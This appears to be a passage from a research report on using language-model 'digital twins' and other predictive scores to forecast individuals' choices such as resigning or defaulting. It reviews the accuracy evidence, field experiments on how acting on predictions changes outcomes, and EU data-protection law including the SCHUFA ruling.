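Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts brought the twins' predictions almost no closer to people's actual responses, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. An employer who built such a twin of an employee would have a prediction that looked personal but mostly reflected how a model expects people of her age, sex and income to answer.

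Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins distorted people's behaviour. The twins differed too little from one another and from the underlying model. They relied on demographic stereotypes, were more accurate for some social groups than for others, and showed political leanings that their human counterparts did not. They were also *hyper-rational*, meaning that they behaved as if they calculated more carefully than people do.

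*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why twins can look accurate even when they capture little about any individual. If employees rate their interest in moving to a rival at 4 out of 7 on average, and nearly all of them answer 3, 4 or 5, then predicting 4 for everyone is rarely off by more than one point. Ahn and colleagues tested this method on four public datasets, predicting each person's answer from the average of other people's answers. It beat the language models on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

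They then asked how much of what the twins missed was predictable. The Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in people's departures from the average answer was stable, and the other 39% was noise that no predictor could capture. The twins explained about 5% of the variation, less than a tenth of what was possible.

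An ordinary regression fitted to the same personal records explained about 15%, nearly three times as much. Unlike the language model, it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. An employer's scoring system has the same advantage over a chatbot, since it learns from past employees who did or did not resign. A chatbot can make predictions without such records, which is convenient but probably makes them less accurate.

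Better models have not clearly solved the problem. In the data from the 19 studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning made the twins' answers more varied but less faithful to the particular person. However, Park and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in a revision of their study, titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Among 200 participants, twins built from both interviews and surveys matched 73% of the person's answers, compared with 61% for twins built from demographics. The richer twins also agreed with the person more often than with a simulation that had no personal information, while the demographic twins agreed more often with that simulation.

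The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a twin does best when its information bears directly on the question. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins captured much more about people's support for policies than about their answers to other questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) accordingly treats a twin's usefulness as something to establish separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate. A twin that accurately reproduces an employee's political views may still be useless for predicting whether she will resign.

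### Records that organisations already hold

Since few employers will interview their staff for two hours to build twins, Kinzinger and Hartmann used existing data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. They chose it because it resembles the customer files and repeat surveys that companies accumulate. They built twins of 500 people with three models that anyone can download, and tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back.

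The best combination scored 78.8% on the closeness measure, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the correlation in the 19 new studies. The twins became more accurate as they received more of a person's answers, but the last quarter of the information added little. Giving the model the raw questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary of the person. The model can run on a company's own computers, so an employer could build such twins without sending staff records to an outside provider.

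The higher correlation doesn't mean that these twins were better at predicting new behaviour. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested them on held-back questions from the same survey that supplied the twins' information, and someone's answers about work, income and household probably reveal a good deal about their other answers. Peng and colleagues asked their participants about new situations. A resignation is more like a new situation, unless the file contains a question about wanting to leave.

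*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, given the Facebook posts of 125 people, could complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. Most of the simulated people stayed close to the average person, and the models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. GPT-4's estimates of openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by 0.5 on average, but by about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

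Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4 and three small models, all well behind today's best, so their results may understate what current models can do with posts. The pattern of errors still matters for predicting choices, because quitting, declining and defaulting are usually the less common outcomes. A twin whose predictions drift towards what a typical person would do will tend to predict that an employee stays, and will be least reliable about the unusual employees whom the employer most wants to identify.

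A person's past answers to the same kind of question help more. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) studied 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, each of whom had rated ten messages meant to help people quit. They gave models a profile of each person and seven of that person's ratings, then had them predict the other three. The best models chose the exact rating, out of five options, for 45% to 49% of the messages, depending on what the participants were rating. Without the earlier ratings, no model exceeded 39%.

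This suggests that twins would predict some of the three decisions better than others. A borrower decides every month whether to pay, so her lender has dozens of earlier examples. An employee has never resigned from his present job, though his CV shows when he left others, and a student may never have had a job offer to decline.

### Chiron, a model trained on people's answers

In November 2026 a team at Peking University released Chiron, a model fine-tuned to measure people's psychological traits and predict their individual behaviour. Its training and test data came from 288,307 personal records and included 1.4 million "decisions" (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*). The researchers gave Chiron part of a person's record and had it predict the rest. Across 29 areas of behaviour it was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to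 41.8% for three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

That is a large gain, but "behaviour" and "decisions" here mostly mean answers to questionnaires. Of the 29 areas, 23 consist of personality tests and attitude surveys. The other six draw on personal writing, such as blogs and social media posts, and cover things like the author's mental health condition or what the author likes to do at weekends.

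Much of the gain may also come from learning how people in general answer particular questionnaires. In the 25 areas its prediction training covered, Chiron was right 52.2% of the time when tested on new people, about ten points better than the best comparison model. In the four areas left out of that training, it was right 39.1% of the time and its lead shrank to about two points. An employer's question about whether someone will resign would be even further from the training data than another personality test.

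Ye and colleagues intend Chiron for scientific research only. They rule out profiling people without authorisation, secretly monitoring them, and automating important decisions about jobs, loans, insurance or medical diagnoses. They also warn that estimates of people's dispositions could enable manipulation. These limits cover most organisations that would want to predict people's choices, but the team has published the model and its code online, so the limits depend largely on users respecting them.

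### Choices in the laboratory

Answering a survey doesn't have the consequences of a real decision such as resigning, which can cost someone their salary. Psychologists and economists get closer to real decisions by having people play games for money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Park and colleagues had their participants play five such games with real payments, and had the twins play them too.

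The twins did much worse here than on the survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices differed from the person's by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as the error from always predicting the average choice (0.28). When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. More information about the person did not make the twins more accurate. A fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

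Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This would affect predictions of resignation. An employee who complains about his job in messages to colleagues may stay for years because he needs the income to pay his mortgage. A digital twin built from those messages would reflect his complaints but might give too little weight to the mortgage.

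Another research team reached a similar result with different tasks. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Centaur's developers later assembled a larger collection of laboratory choices and found that describing the person to an ordinary chat model did not improve its predictions of individuals. Fine-tuning on recorded choices, however, let Centaur predict people it had not been trained on and also carried over to new tasks. In the laboratory, then, records of many people's choices have been more useful than a description of one person, but a company would need comparable records of real resignations to predict who will resign this way.

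### Real decisions

There appears to be no published test of how often a language model correctly predicts whether a particular employee will resign, student will decline an offer, or borrower will stop paying, with the predictions recorded beforehand and checked against what happened. The closest evidence comes from people's life histories.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned German Socio-Economic Panel records into written life histories and fine-tuned a language model on them. The data covered 65,606 people, and the researchers tested the model on 13,121 whom it had not seen. The model read a person's history up to some point and predicted which of 20 types of event came next, such as starting, changing or ending a job, marrying, divorcing, falling ill or dying. It predicted the right type 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning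 method. It predicted both the type of event and the person's age when it happened correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

These are real events, and the improvement in timing is substantial. But the test differs from an employer's question in several ways:

- The model knows that some event comes next, whereas an employer wants to know whether anything will happen within a year.
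- The event types don't separate a resignation from a dismissal.
- Some events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start.
- Where the records showed no earlier retirement, the researchers entered one at 67, the statutory age, which makes some retirements easy to predict.

The model was also least accurate about people between 20 and 30, when many take and leave their first jobs. It predicts one future without a reliable probability, a problem that Liu, Xi and colleagues say developers must solve before anyone applies the model to individuals. A lender that sets interest rates by risk could do little with a prediction of default without a probability.

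Researchers can also check simulated customers against real purchases, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) does. The paper points out a design problem in τ-bench, a test of AI agents in which a language model plays the customer. The model receives a goal and ends the conversation only when it has achieved it, so the customer cannot decide against the purchase. A simulation designed this way can't predict whether a student will refuse a job, because the developer has already decided whether she wants it.

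More personal data may not close the gap. The Fragile Families Challenge tested only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the data behind the Challenge to test 484 outcomes, covering education, health, money and relationships. They had over 15,000 items of information about the families and used up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones the complex models usually did little better than a very simple one. These results make it unlikely that the Challenge missed a large group of easily predicted outcomes. However, the study used conventional machine learning and predicted six years ahead, so a language model forecasting next month could do better.

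### The 90% claim for Thorsten-4

Companies already sell predictions of a kind researchers have not tested. On 12 November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model" that predicts how people think, decide and act. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), customers can give it interview transcripts, emails or chats, and it assesses 50 traits and simulates how the person might respond in different situations. The company reports 90% predictive accuracy. It says its research involved more than 7,000 participants and that it checked the model's outputs against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour.

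Checking predictions against later behaviour is the right kind of test, but the 90% figure, like the accuracy figures for staff models, means little unless we know which behaviour was predicted, over what period, and how common it was. If the company measured closeness on a scale, the figure could be high partly by chance, since random answers scored 0.629 in the test by Peng and colleagues. If it mainly compared the model with personality tests, the figure shows how well the model matches people's present traits, not how well it predicts their future choices.

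Independent research gives reasons to doubt that text reveals so much. MoveTheNeedle.news cites an analysis of studies covering more than 85,000 people, in which counts of the kinds of words someone uses explained about 5% of the differences in self-reported personality. Language models do better: Chiron's estimates of traits from personal writing had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, or about 15% of the differences. That is still far from enough to predict what one person will do, since predicting actions from traits adds further uncertainty.

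Millionways's other evidence doesn't settle the question. The company says several executive search firms compared the model's readings with their own assessments, but agreement between the model and recruiters doesn't show that either was right about how a candidate would behave in the job. An unnamed hedge fund began trading $50 million using the company's signals, but the 37% return that millionways cites came from testing, excludes trading costs, and concerns share prices rather than the choices of identified people.

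A convincing test of how well Thorsten-4, or any chatbot, predicts resignations would be simple to design. An employer would record the chatbot's probability, on a fixed date, that each of several thousand employees will resign within a year. A year later, it would compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of the base rate and of a basic model that used only age, pay and length of service. The employer would have to hide the predictions from managers until then, so that nobody acted on them.

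## Experiments and surveys on what predictions do to people

Hiding predictions from managers is a good way to test how accurate the predictions are, but organisations make predictions to act on them. Phone companies and schools have provided detailed evidence of how acting on predictions affects people.

### Phone calls that drove customers away

Phone companies try to predict which customers will leave so that they can give them a reason to stay. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (2016), tested one such campaign at a South American phone company whose customers were not under contract. All 64,147 customers in the experiment regularly spent more than their monthly plan covered and would have saved money on a larger plan. The company picked 54,089 of them at random, phoned them to recommend a larger plan, and offered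 those who switched $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

Within three months, 10.0% of the customers the company phoned had left, compared with 6.4% of those it didn't call. The calls therefore drove away nearly 2,000 people.

The company could easily have missed this. Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left, compared with 10.1% of the 53,261 who turned it down. A manager who compared only the customers who accepted with those who got no call would have concluded that the campaign worked, but people who accept a new plan probably meant to stay anyway.

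Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons why the calls led more customers to leave. The call may have broken customers' habit of staying put, and it may have reminded them how much they were overspending. In support of the first, even customers who refused the offer went on to change plans more often than those who got no call (8.2% against 6.5%). In support of the second, the researchers point out that the calls raised departures by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending was falling, a common sign that someone will leave, compared with 2.4 points among customers whose spending was rising.

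They conclude that contact is most harmful for the people already most at risk, but their figures only weakly support this. Among customers who got no call, 6.3% of those with falling spending left, compared with 6.6% of those with rising spending. Falling spending seems to have identified people who would react badly to a call, rather than people who were about to leave anyway.

The company also chose these customers because they overspent, which earlier research had linked to leaving, not because a model had scored each one's risk. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company acts on a warning sign, but not how customers with high individual scores would have reacted. A manager who asks a contented employee whether he is thinking of leaving might also give him the idea, though changing jobs is a much bigger step than changing phone companies.

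### Who responds to an offer

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, asked whether the customers most likely to leave are the right ones to contact. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, she used two more field experiments. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. She used the results to estimate how much the offer changed each customer's chance of leaving.

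Ascarza estimated from experimental data that targeting the customers who responded most to the offer, instead of those most likely to leave, would have lowered the departure rate by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting those most likely to leave would have increased departures. Ascarza did not run the two approaches as rival campaigns.

For example, one customer may have a 60% chance of leaving whether or not she gets a gift, while another has a 30% chance that a gift would cut to 10%. A risk score ranks the first customer higher, even though a gift wouldn't make her more likely to stay.

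Employers often justify resignation scores by saying that the scores help managers keep people. These experiments suggest that even an accurate score is, on its own, a poor guide to which employees a raise would keep. To spend its money well, an employer would also have to estimate how a raise would affect each employee's decision to stay. That estimate is more useful to the employer in a pay negotiation than the score, because it identifies the people who would stay without a raise.

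### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The US state of Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to Liu and colleagues. The system used more than 40 data items, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Leaving school, like defaulting on a loan, is only partly a choice, and the system also counted pupils who stayed on and graduated late as not finishing on time.

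*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the risk scores of about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label, so roughly 16,000 pupils with that label graduated on time.

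To test whether the label had any effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The state labelled a pupil high risk if her estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below that line were almost alike, except that only those below it got the label.

The label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. A large self-fulfilling effect is unlikely, because a label that seriously discouraged pupils or their teachers would have lowered graduation by more than two points. These findings apply only to pupils near the cutoff, 1,888 of whom were in the analysis, and may not hold for pupils with much lower scores.

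Schools' responses may explain the uncertain result. The state recommended that they help high-risk pupils first but didn't require it, and the help varied from school to school. About a third of districts didn't regularly look at the scores, although the analysis left out districts that never logged on.

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students describe discovering the dropout prediction system in their second-last year of high school, including lists with a green, yellow or red label beside each pupil's name. They were shocked, thought it wrong that their skin colour affected the label, and complained that the system was "often wrong". The 16,000 pupils who graduated despite a high-risk label support that last complaint. The students hadn't known about the labels, so the evaluation probably measures how schools used them more than how pupils react to learning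 their label.

Perdomo and colleagues found a different racial problem, which was that the scores understated every group's chance of graduating, but more so for white pupils. White pupils with scores of about 0.35 and non-white pupils with scores of about 0.6 actually graduated at the same rate, 80%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

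That finding doesn't contradict the students' complaint. Suppose the state flags 50 of every 100 Black pupils and 5 of every 100 white pupils, and 60% of flagged pupils in both groups graduate on time. If 90% of the other Black pupils and 96% of the other white pupils also graduate, the overall rates are 75% and 94%, which were Wisconsin's actual rates in 2019–20. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but 30 of the 75 Black graduates were flagged, compared with 3 of the 94 white graduates. A Black future graduate is therefore more than twelve times as likely to be flagged as a white one.

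Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only facts about pupils' schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of pupils this model rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of those picked by a model that also used individual data. Perdomo and colleagues argue that helping either group would do about as much good. A school-based approach would miss some struggling pupils in successful schools, but it would not label any pupil. This approach works in Wisconsin because the state's school districts are so unequal. An employer could forecast resignations by department in the same way only if its departments differed as sharply.

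### How acting on a prediction can make it right

A simple formula shows how a self-fulfilling prediction can fool the predictor. Suppose an employer reacts to employees' scores, and its reaction changes their chance of resigning in proportion to the score:

true risk = a + b × predicted risk

Here *a* is the risk if the employer doesn't react, and *b* is how strongly its reaction raises or lowers that risk. A prediction *p* proves right if p = a + b × p, which means that

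p = a / (1 − b)

Suppose *a* is 8%, and *b* is 0.2 because managers stop giving interesting work to people with high scores. The prediction that proves right is 8% ÷ 0.8 = 10%. If the employer gives 1,000 such employees a score of 10%, about 100 will resign. The score looks perfectly calibrated even though 20 of those 100 resigned because of how their managers treated them.

With a retention bonus, *b* is negative. If *a* is 30% and *b* is −0.5, the prediction that proves right is 30% ÷ 1.5 = 20%. An employer that correctly predicted that 30% of employees would leave without a bonus would pay larger bonuses than if it had predicted 20%, and only 15% would leave. Its prediction would look far too high because the bonuses had persuaded employees to stay.

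An employer can arrive at these figures without meaning to. In the first example, a model fitted to records that predate the use of scores predicts that 8% will resign. Managers react, and 9.6% resign. The next year's model predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% resign. After a few more years the prediction settles at 10%, and the employer may think its model has simply improved. In the bonus example, the prediction swings from 30% to 15% to 22.5% before settling near 20%. If *b* were −1, the prediction would never settle. A prediction of 30% would lead to bonuses that kept everyone, so the next model would predict 0%, the bonuses would stop, and 30% would leave again.

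Machine-learning researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes *performative*. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the idea to the field in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. They called a model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the outcomes it influenced leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated refitting leads to a stable model if people's outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions. But a stable model can still be bad for the people it scores. The 10% score is stable, yet because of it 2% of the employees lose jobs they would have kept.

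Checking calibration cannot reveal this, because an 8% risk that managers push up to 10% produces the same records as a risk that was 10% all along. The employer could find out by hiding the scores of a randomly chosen half of its staff from their managers. If 8% of that half resigned and 10% of the others did, the difference would be the effect of using the scores. The phone company ran this kind of comparison. If it had predicted that 10% of its overspending customers would leave and then phoned them all, the prediction would have been right, but the calls would have caused 3.6 of the ten percentage points.

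Perdomo and colleagues also looked for the effect in Wisconsin without an experiment. They checked whether adding the state's scores to the rest of a pupil's data improved forecasts of graduation. If schools had changed pupils' outcomes by acting on the scores, the scores might carry information missing from the other data. Like the comparison at the cut-off, this test couldn't rule out that the scores had no effect.

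Real reactions are less regular than the formula. Recipients often use a cut-off, as Wisconsin did, so a tiny difference in score can lead to very different treatment. The value of *b* can also vary from person to person. Suppose every employee has a 10% risk of resigning and gets a score of 10%. Half have managers who respond with a raise (*b* = −0.5), and half have managers who give up on them (*b* = 0.5). Then 5% of the first group and 15% of the second resign. The average is still 10%, so an employer that looked only at the total would not see that the scores had made the second group three times as likely to resign as the first.

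### Giving up a sure dollar

A prediction might also change people's choices simply because they know it exists. Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. Players can take both boxes or only Box B. Naito and Shirado told players that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the prediction was that they would take Box B alone.

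By the time the player chooses, nothing can change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. No AI actually made a prediction, and the researchers set the contents themselves. For comparison, they told other players that a random device had filled the box. In a third experiment, people read three everyday stories with a similar structure and said what they would do.

| Share who gave up the sure gain | No prediction | Predicted by AI | Predicted by a human expert |
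|---|---|---|---|
| First game (200 people) | 26% | 41% | not tested |
| Second game (601 people) | 15% | 42–45% | not tested |
| Everyday stories (303 people) | 11% | 27% | 37% |

When they believed an AI had predicted their choice, about 43% of players gave up a guaranteed dollar and took only Box B, which held either $3 or nothing. They earned $3 instead of $4 if the box was full, and nothing instead of $1 if it was empty.

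Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily a mistake, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's paradox. A player may reason that her choice is evidence of what the AI predicted, so Box B is probably full if she takes only that box. If the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B pays 3*p* dollars on average, and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. In the second game, players on average thought the AI would be right about 62 or 63 times in 100, slightly below that threshold. Players who gave up the dollar didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both boxes did.

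Naito and Shirado think the prediction led people to treat their own choice as tied to it, and so to consider fewer possible futures. That probably describes some of the players, but others said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected. One thought the AI would expect caution, so she took only Box B, which would have been empty if she was right. Those players were trying to outwit the AI and had misunderstood the rules, so the 43% overstates how many deferred to it.

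One of the everyday stories resembles the Rikunabi case. A job-seeker has finished her interviews at one company, which uses an AI to predict whether candidates will interview elsewhere. The company makes offers only to candidates it expects won't, and its decision is already final. A second, equally attractive company then invites her to an interview. Going can no longer affect the first company's decision, but one participant would have declined so as not to "jeopardize getting an offer". Another wouldn't want to work for a company that hired this way.

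If real candidates reacted like the first participant, an employer could weaken their position without contacting them, because they would have no rival offer to bargain with. Japan's labour ministry expressed a similar fear when it wrote that sharing information about students' job-hunting could make them more timid. The experiment is some evidence for that fear, but the figures in the table combine all three stories, whose effects differed in size, and participants had nothing at stake when they answered. The effect is also not specific to AI, since more people gave up the sure gain when a human expert made the prediction.

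In a fourth experiment, 201 people played the game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them the AI always predicted they would take only Box B, and for the other half it always predicted they would take both. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The increase came from the players for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. More and more of them took both, which was sensible because it earned them more money. The prediction came true because the AI controlled the payoffs, not because players trusted it. An employer that expects a worker to leave and so never promotes her has the same kind of control. Still, 31% of these players took only Box B in the last round, twice the share among players in the earlier experiment who thought the contents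 were random.

### People shown what an AI infers about them

Naito and Shirado's experiments mainly measured people's choices, not their feelings about what an AI infers about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chats. Each participant exported their chat history into a tool that listed inferences about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals, along with the messages behind each one. Participants then rated about twelve inferences each, 215 in all. They chose half, and the tool picked the rest from those it classed as most sensitive.

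On average, participants were interested rather than upset, and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

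Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but they were uncomfortable with 15 that they considered right, as well as 22 that they considered wrong. They wanted to correct the wrong ones and often wanted to control who could see the right ones. Only control over who sees an inference applies fully to predictions of choices, since an employee can't correct a claim about a resignation that may or may not happen next year.

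Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 if ChatGPT's provider used it to improve later conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it, and 2.3 if outside software used it to act for the user. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about employers or lenders, which have more power over people than most advertisers.

This helps explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Many Japanese students surveyed after the Rikunabi scandal said they would use the site less, while Monteiro's participants were mostly curious about inferences from their private chats. But the students were reacting to a company that had secretly given information about them to employers. Monteiro's participants had volunteered, saw the inferences first, and could keep them from the researchers. They were much less comfortable when they imagined the inferences going to outsiders.

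The ChatGPT study is small, and its participants were mostly young Americans who knew a lot about AI, so the averages may not hold for other people. It also covers people's present traits and goals, not predictions of what they will decide. A participant who is intrigued to read that she values independence might be alarmed to read that she will probably resign by June, even if the second claim is based on the first.

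### Scores at work

Employees' objections to being scored often concern secrecy and punishment. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from their keystrokes, screen content, messages and emails, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A judge declined to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". The allegations are evidence of what some employees fear, but they concern scores for past work, so they show little about how people react to predictions of their own choices.

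The same article quotes Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics. He distinguishes listening to staff, which is open and reports only general themes, from monitoring them, which is often secret and leads to punishment. He warns that employers who listen without explaining how they use the data will lose trust immediately and take years to rebuild it. He also advises employers who want to predict who will leave to combine data on behaviour, survey answers and written comments. In practice, this conflicts with his example of acceptable listening, which depends on not identifying anyone, because a resignation score has to be about a named person. He offers no measurements of the loss of trust.

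Surveys can't replace experiments here, because people's opinions of a prediction may differ from its effect on them. The Wisconsin students objected to labels that may have slightly helped pupils graduate. The phone customers received an offer that would have saved them money, and more of them left.

None of these experiments gave anyone a real prediction of their own resignation or default. An employer could test the effects of resignation predictions by scoring all its staff and randomly choosing whether each score is shown to only the manager, only the employee, both, or neither. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of managers' reactions from the effect of employees learning their own scores.

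To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resignations from 10% to 12% at the usual significance level, the trial would have to compare two groups of about 3,800 people each. That is slightly more than the staff of the Royal Berkshire trust, which already has a tool that could produce the scores. Colleagues also talk to one another, so researchers might have to assign whole teams to the same group, which would require even more people.

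Researchers would have to record other outcomes besides resignations. A manager who gives up on an employee may deprive him of training, pay and interesting projects without driving him out, and an employee who learns that he is expected to leave may stop asking for promotion.

A lender could run a simpler trial with borrowers who have the same score. It could charge a randomly chosen half the usual higher rate for that score and the rest a lower rate. If fewer borrowers defaulted at the lower rate, the difference would show how much of the predicted risk came from the rate the lender charged.

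## European Union law on predicting choices

The trials described above would need scores for thousands of employees or borrowers, and European Union law limits who may compute such scores and what they may do with them. No EU law treats predictions about people's choices as a separate category. But legislators and courts have singled out several kinds, including predictions that someone will fail to repay a loan, commit a crime or join a union, and their reasons for doing so bear on whether such predictions do a distinct kind of harm.

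### Profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its examples of profiling include analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, economic situation, health, "reliability" and "behaviour". It treats inferences about the present and predictions about the future alike, so a customer marked as pregnant has the same rights as an employee predicted to resign. This fits Matsumi and Solove's complaint that data protection law takes little account of time.

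The right to object, in Article 21, suits predictions fairly well because the person doesn't have to prove the prediction false. It applies when an organisation relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task. The person gives reasons relating to her situation, and the organisation must stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh hers or needs the data for a legal claim. She needs no reasons if the purpose is direct marketing, so a travel agency that predicts who will soon take a holiday in order to advertise to them must stop when a customer objects. However, a person can object only if she knows the prediction exists, and few people do.

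The right to correct inaccurate data, in Article 16, is a worse fit. The student can make the company fix her degree subject, which may change her score, but correcting the score itself is harder. Guidelines that the EU's national data protection regulators revised in 2018 give a medical example, in which a surgery's computer places a man in the group most likely to get heart disease. The regulators say this isn't necessarily inaccurate even if he never gets the disease, since it means only that he is more likely to. He may add a statement to his record, perhaps with the result of a better model. The student could likewise add a note that she intends to accept the offer, but a recruiter could read the note and still believe the score.

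The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar problem in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam. It held that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, so personal data can include opinions. It also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use the right of correction to replace his wrong answers, because they accurately record what he knew on the day. An employer could similarly argue that a score predicting an employee's resignation accurately records what its model estimated at the time. The employee could reasonably reply that the employer keeps the score to guide current decisions about him, and that the GDPR requires it to keep data up to date where necessary. That reply helps only if the score is outdated, so it wouldn't help him challenge a recent score that misjudges him.

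Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises them, or she explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article was easy to avoid when one company computed the score and another sent the refusal, since each could say that it hadn't made an automated decision.

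### When a credit score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023 in Case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner took no further action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether computing the score was itself an automated decision.

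The score was a choice prediction in part. SCHUFA estimated the probability of future behaviour, such as repaying a loan, by assigning a person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that she would behave as they had. The Court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- It read "decision" broadly, so that the word can include the calculation of a probability as well as a formal refusal.
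- It found that SCHUFA's calculation was automated and met the definition of profiling.
- It accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly.

The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it computes a person's ability to meet future payments and a third party "draws strongly" on the result to enter, carry out or end a contract with that person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody could give the applicant an explanation. The agency wouldn't have to give one because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had produced the score.

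If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below its threshold, the agency that calculated the scores has in effect decided those cases, even if a bank employee signs every letter. If the bank refuses only 40 of the 100 after looking at their income and savings, the agency probably hasn't made a decision, although it calculated the scores in the same way. The prediction's legal status therefore depends on what its recipient does with it, which the predictor may not know. Under this test, Recruit Career would have been making decisions about Japanese students if its clients had relied strongly on its star ratings to choose whom to hire, whatever their contracts said.

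The ruling supports the view that the harm lies in how recipients use predictions. A score that nobody reads is outside Article 22. The Court's reasoning doesn't depend on the score being about the future, since it would also apply if an agency estimated an applicant's present income and a bank nearly always followed the estimate.

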